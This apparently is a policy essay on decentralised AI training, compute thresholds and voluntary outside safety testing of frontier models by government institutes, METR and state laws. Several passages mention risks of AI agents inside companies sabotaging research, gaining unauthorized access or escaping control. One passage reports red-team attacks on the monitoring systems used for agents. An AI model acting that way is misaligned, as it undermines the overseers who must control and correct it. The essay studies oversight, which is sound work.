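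A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending that much data takes four seconds at 400 gigabits a second, a typical speed for a link inside an AI cluster, and about 27 minutes at 1 gigabit a second, a fast home connection. If the calculations for one step took ten seconds, a machine on the home connection would spend more than 99% of its time waiting.

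The remedy is to synchronise less often. Each group trains alone for hundreds of steps, and then the groups combine their accumulated changes. With 500 steps of ten seconds between exchanges, the machine calculates for 5,000 seconds and sends for 1,600, so it spends 76% of its time calculating. Storing each change in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the sending time to 400 seconds and raises that share to 93%.

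In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach, which they called DiLoCo. Training on eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less often than usual produced models about as good as normal training did. But their largest model had only 400 million parameters. The groups' copies of the model also diverge as they train separately, and the averaged model tends to get worse as the number of groups grows.

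Memory is another limit, because the 100-billion-parameter model would fill two and a half H100s, and training needs several times more memory for working data. Participants in these projects therefore mostly contribute eight-chip data-centre servers rather than home computers. Participants may also drop out or send false results, and the organisers have to detect this.

A training run takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model trains on. This estimate allows a comparison with models trained in the ordinary way. For DeepSeek's V3, it counts only the 37 billion parameters active at any one time.

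| Training run | Where | Active parameters | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Servers on three continents | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Participants across the internet | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | One cluster | 37 billion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025), Epoch AI's estimate | xAI's own cluster | Not published | 5 × 10²⁶ |

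Covenant-72B, one of the largest public training runs on scattered computers, used about a thousandth as many operations as Grok 4, and the leading models of 2026 have probably used more than Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in scattered runs was growing about 20-fold a year, against about fivefold for the largest runs. At those rates the gap would close in about five years. That seems unlikely, because rapid growth is much easier from a tiny base, and organisers would soon have to recruit tens of thousands of servers whose owners could earn more by renting them out.

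Even enthusiasts for distributed training use a single site when they can. Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, trained its INTELLECT-3 model in 2025 on one cluster of 512 chips. Some kinds of training are easier to distribute than others, though. Earlier that year, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the successful attempts. Distant machines can generate the attempts with little communication. Developers now spend a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning, so the communication bottleneck may matter less than the calculation above suggests.

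For now, pooled training is a poor way to escape oversight, because public runs recruit openly and their organisers want attention. The leading companies also connect data centres in different cities, but these are very large sites joined by the companies' own fast networks. The American rule of November 2026 already accounts for this with rented chips by counting linked data centres together.

### Thresholds that cheaper training wears down

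Pooled training would most weaken rules that depend on how a cluster is defined. A run spread across many small sites would not have triggered the cluster reporting requirement in the 2023 executive order, however large the total. A threshold on total training operations, such as the EU's 10²⁵, applies wherever the chips are. The AI Act also puts its duties on whoever places the model on the European market, so it can apply to a pooled project's organiser even if nobody owns all the computers. Checking the number of operations would be harder, because no single provider would have complete records.

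Better algorithms weaken both kinds of threshold. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate it falls tenfold in 27 months, so performance that takes 10²⁵ operations to reach today would take 10²⁴ by early 2029. DeepSeek V3 was already a strong model, and its training used about a third of the compute that the EU set as its threshold.

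Meanwhile, richer developers keep training models above the threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, but it also misses more models that are as capable as the ones that alarmed legislators when they set it.

The European Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it if the model's abilities warrant it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute should serve only as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued the same year that the link between compute and risk was too unstable for thresholds to work well. All three accept that compute is an imperfect measure, but they disagree about whether regulators have anything better to use before a model exists. One advantage of compute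 is that a developer can estimate it before training starts.

Lowering the threshold would bring in many more organisations. At 40% of an H100's peak speed and $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million in chip time. A tenth as many would cost $1.4 million, which a university department or a modest start-up could afford. Most of these organisations would not be building anything dangerous.

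## 2023–2026: AI developers and voluntary safety testing

A compute threshold can identify models that deserve a closer look, but someone still has to test them. As of December 2026, no law in Britain or the United States requires developers to submit models to outside testers before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and some have stayed out, joined only part of a scheme or restricted what testers could publish.

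### Government testers

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Leading developers let its staff test new models, often before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The staff can report alarming findings to the developer, who decides what to do. The institute cannot delay a release and has no legal power to demand access to a model.

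The institute has sometimes received access to models late or not at all. According to Time magazine, Google gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 only after releasing the model to the public. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

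Pressure from Washington probably explains much of this. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, and dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Texas power companies stayed off the interstate grid to escape their own national regulator, whereas the AI developers' own government wanted them to avoid a foreign tester. A developer risks much more by annoying the government that controls its chip exports and buys its software than by disappointing one that cannot compel it to do anything.

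On 13 October Britain and Canada agreed that their institutes would share information about risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). If the institutes ran joint tests, a developer that withheld a model from one would be withholding it from both, though neither could do much about it.

The AI Security Institute can test, without anyone's permission, models that are free for anyone to download, but it gets them at the same time as everyone else, including criminals. It measured the hacking abilities of two such Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

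The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence.

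The centre plays a minor part in the newest federal scheme, which President Trump created by executive order on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told security officials to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, so a developer can still release a model that shows alarming hacking abilities.

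Developers and the public know little about how the scheme works. The White House finalised it on 3 August without disclosing the document, the test measures or the start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. There is good reason to keep a test of hacking skills secret, since publishing it would teach both hackers and models what to practise. But in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges each model against it. With the details secret, nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments.

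On 29 September, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Anthropic and, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, all of it voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

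The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Ten days later, its AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Voluntary rules can become law, as the power companies' reliability standards did in 2005.

### Companies that test one another's claims

The developers also have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members share information about vulnerabilities and threats and publish guidance on how to test models. The Forum does not license models or decide whether a member may release one, and a member that left would lose little except access to this information. In that respect it resembles the clubs Fraser and Hollander describe, whose members stay only while they are better off as members.

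METR, a non-profit group of AI researchers, says it has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they meter use. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. Its only sanction is to publish critical findings.

In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with vague questions, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the release of the model the report covered, Claude Opus 4.6. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, but customers were already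 using the model.

### Redacted evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a team from METR this access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

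Anthropic could still remove things. The first large product of this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

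Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions and roughly how much is missing, but cannot follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusions. This matters more than usual because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

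Redaction was much less of a problem earlier in the year. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the report. This may be because the pilot covered the risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control, which all four companies would like to avoid, whereas information about how fast a company's research is moving, and why, would be valuable to its rivals.

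Publication may have influenced Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed in current models, so the filing does not show that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

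### Meta and xAI and the European code

The European Union began with a law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, written by outside experts, as one way to comply. Its safety chapter commits developers to send the Commission a report on each such model when it goes on the market and, in many cases, to have outside evaluators test the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code.

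Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

Both companies must still comply with the Act. A developer that has not signed the code must show its compliance in some other way, and the Commission has said it may ask such developers for more information. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model taken off the European market. Meta is therefore in much the same position as American banks outside the Federal Reserve after 1980, which owed reserves whether or not they used its services. Meta avoided the code's specific commitments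 and kept some freedom to argue about what the Act requires.

A developer would have to stay out of Europe to escape European oversight entirely. Meta has done that with individual products. In July 2024 it said it would withhold from the EU a version of its Llama model that handled images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The immediate dispute was about privacy law, but the episode shows that a developer can keep a single model out of the European market. Some of the burden fell on European companies that wanted to build on the model.

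Meta's refusal is hard to explain as hostility to testing itself, because the company joined METR's pilot in early 2026 and signed the White House accord. Neither carries a penalty, whereas promises under the code could be used against a company in a dispute over fines. This fits the opt-out condition well, since Meta declined the only scheme where P was more than zero. But Meta may simply have wanted to please the president, who dislikes European regulation of American companies.

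### Models that nobody outside can use

Most testing happens around a release. The British institute wants access before a model reaches the public, the American scheme's 30-day period runs up to a model's release to trusted partners, and the EU's duties start when a developer places a model on the market. A recital in the AI Act suggests that a model does not count as on the market if it is used only for internal processes, does not affect people's rights and is not essential to a product sold to others. A developer that uses its strongest model only internally can therefore avoid many of these schemes without refusing to take part.

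Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Their motive seems to be safety, but keeping models internal would limit outside scrutiny just as much as if that were the goal. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

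In its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued that testing before release was not enough. Before a model is released, thieves can steal it from the developer's computers, staff can misuse it, and a model working as an agent inside the company can sabotage research or gain unauthorized access to systems.

A developer that withholds a model gives up the revenue from selling it, which is K in the opt-out condition. But a strong model also does useful work for its owner, and if METR is right that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, this work is worth a lot. It offsets more of K as models get better at AI research, so developers can most easily justify keeping their most capable models for internal use. A testing scheme tied to release would then miss the models its designers were most worried about.

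A fixed schedule would handle this better. METR's pilot examined agents in use inside four companies during a set month, whether or not any of them was about to launch something. California has put part of this idea into law.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which costs about $140 million at the H100 rental prices used earlier. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within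 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

A developer cannot escape these duties by building its own data centre, because the law applies regardless of whose chips the developer uses. Keeping a model internal avoids only some of the duties, since the duty to report on internal use applies whether or not the model is released. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it does not require outside testing, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

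New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Unlike California's law, it is meant for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a model that a developer uses only in its San Francisco office may fall outside it. A developer that sells access to New Yorkers can escape the law only by ending those sales, and few would give up customers such as New York's banks and law firms to avoid the reporting requirements.

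Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits are due every year, whether or not a developer releases a model. Developers will also have a legal duty to give an outside auditor access, which neither California nor New York requires. If the law survives until 2028, a developer that drops one evaluator will have to hire another.

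### Anthropic's draft bill

Congress could replace much of this. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. The bill would have let evaluators work without a licence, allowed the government to block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

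There is a decent argument for making the government go to court. The administration that would have applied the law had recently told developers to keep models away from British testers, and without that requirement, officials could block models for political reasons. But the evidence of an imminent catastrophe would mostly be in the developer's own records. A government that depended on voluntary access would struggle to prove its case in time, unless the bill also gave it a right to those records.

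The lack of a licence for evaluators is harder to defend, because a developer could choose the evaluator least likely to cause trouble. Company audits have the same problem, since companies choose and pay their own auditors. Regulators have responded by licensing auditors and punishing bad ones, with mixed success. Still, having no licence would keep the market open to newcomers and prevent a government from using licensing to shut out evaluators it disliked.

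### Who else could insist on a test

Even without a law, safety testing could become hard for AI developers to avoid if someone they depend on demanded it. For example, Visa, Mastercard and their competitors require any business that takes their cards to follow a common security standard, and most shops comply because refusing cards would cost them more than complying.

The US government is the most likely buyer to play this role in AI. TechTarget points out that the June order's voluntary review might not be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for their contracts. If agencies bought only models that had gone through the review, a developer that stayed out would lose those sales, which would count towards V. That would deter a company that wants military and intelligence work from opting out, but would have little effect on one that earns its money from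 advertising or consumer subscriptions.

Insurers could ask for a test before covering a company against losses caused by its AI. From the 1890s, American fire insurers similarly paid for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. Those insurers could learn from many past fires, but insurers today have much less evidence for pricing the risk of an AI model that helps someone attack a power grid. The largest developers can also afford to go without cover.

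A cloud company could refuse to host models that had not been independently tested, much as Heim and colleagues would have it refuse customers who break compute rules. But the companies enforcing this requirement would partly be the ones it is meant to constrain. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the largest American cloud providers, all develop models and have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. A single cloud company that insisted on testing would also lose customers to the others. If the companies agreed to insist on it together, they might face an antitrust suit like the one West Texas Utilities brought over the Texas companies' agreement to stay inside the state, and they would not have the Texas companies' defence that Congress had allowed the choice.

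### What testing costs developers

Developers complain about delay more than any other cost. An unsigned draft of the June order would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows 30. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, each day of delay would cost about $27 million in revenue, so 14 days would cost about $380 million, 30 days $820 million and 90 days almost $2.5 billion.

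These are upper limits, because a developer can prepare the launch while the government tests the model, but the fines in the state laws would still be too small to enforce a waiting period. New York's maximum fine for a first violation equals the cost of about 53 minutes of delay in this example. That may be enough to enforce a law that only requires documents, because they cost little to produce. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in sales, more than it would lose by waiting 30 days.

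Developers also worry about losing ground to rivals who do not wait. If downloadable Chinese models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, a 30-day wait uses up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. But the short lag is also a reason to test, because an ability that testers find in a closed American model will probably be in a downloadable one within the year, and the warning gives banks and hospitals time to repair their software first.

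Testers can also leak secrets. An evaluator with an employee's access can see much of what a spy would want, and evaluators are small organisations with many enemies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts on public models in March 2026 and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information and called both incidents near-misses. Working inside the developer's offices reduces this risk because the evidence never has to leave, but it makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer.

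### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

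The point about authority is the strongest. In his September pledge, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. But a bank cannot remove its supervisors, and they can order it to change what it does. METR has neither that protection nor that power, so P stays near zero however thorough its work is.

The strength of the staffing objection depends on how much assessment is required. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Doing the same at five companies four times a year would take 550 person-weeks, or about 12 full-time staff. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford that. It could not assess ten such questions at every company, which is closer to what a bank supervisor does.

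The influence of social ties is harder to judge. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the work, and its published reviews have been blunter than one would expect from Gyges's argument. Close ties also exist partly because few people can evaluate a leading model, and those who can tend to have worked with the people who build one. A friendly evaluator might still hesitate to report a seriously damaging finding, and outsiders would have trouble noticing, especially when the company can redact the evidence.

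### Small developers and unseen risks

Testing is a heavier burden for small developers. If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year, 27.5 weeks of work comes to about $240,000. That is under 2% of the chip cost of a $14 million training run, but 17% of a $1.4 million one. The revenue thresholds in California and New York spare small companies most of this burden, but a start-up with little revenue and ample investor funding can also fall below them while training a model as large as an established company's.

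Developers that exclude outside testers also risk missing security flaws, and the best evidence of this comes from the companies that let testers in. In early 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Both companies employ large security teams, which had missed these flaws. METR has not published a test of this kind for Google, Meta or xAI.
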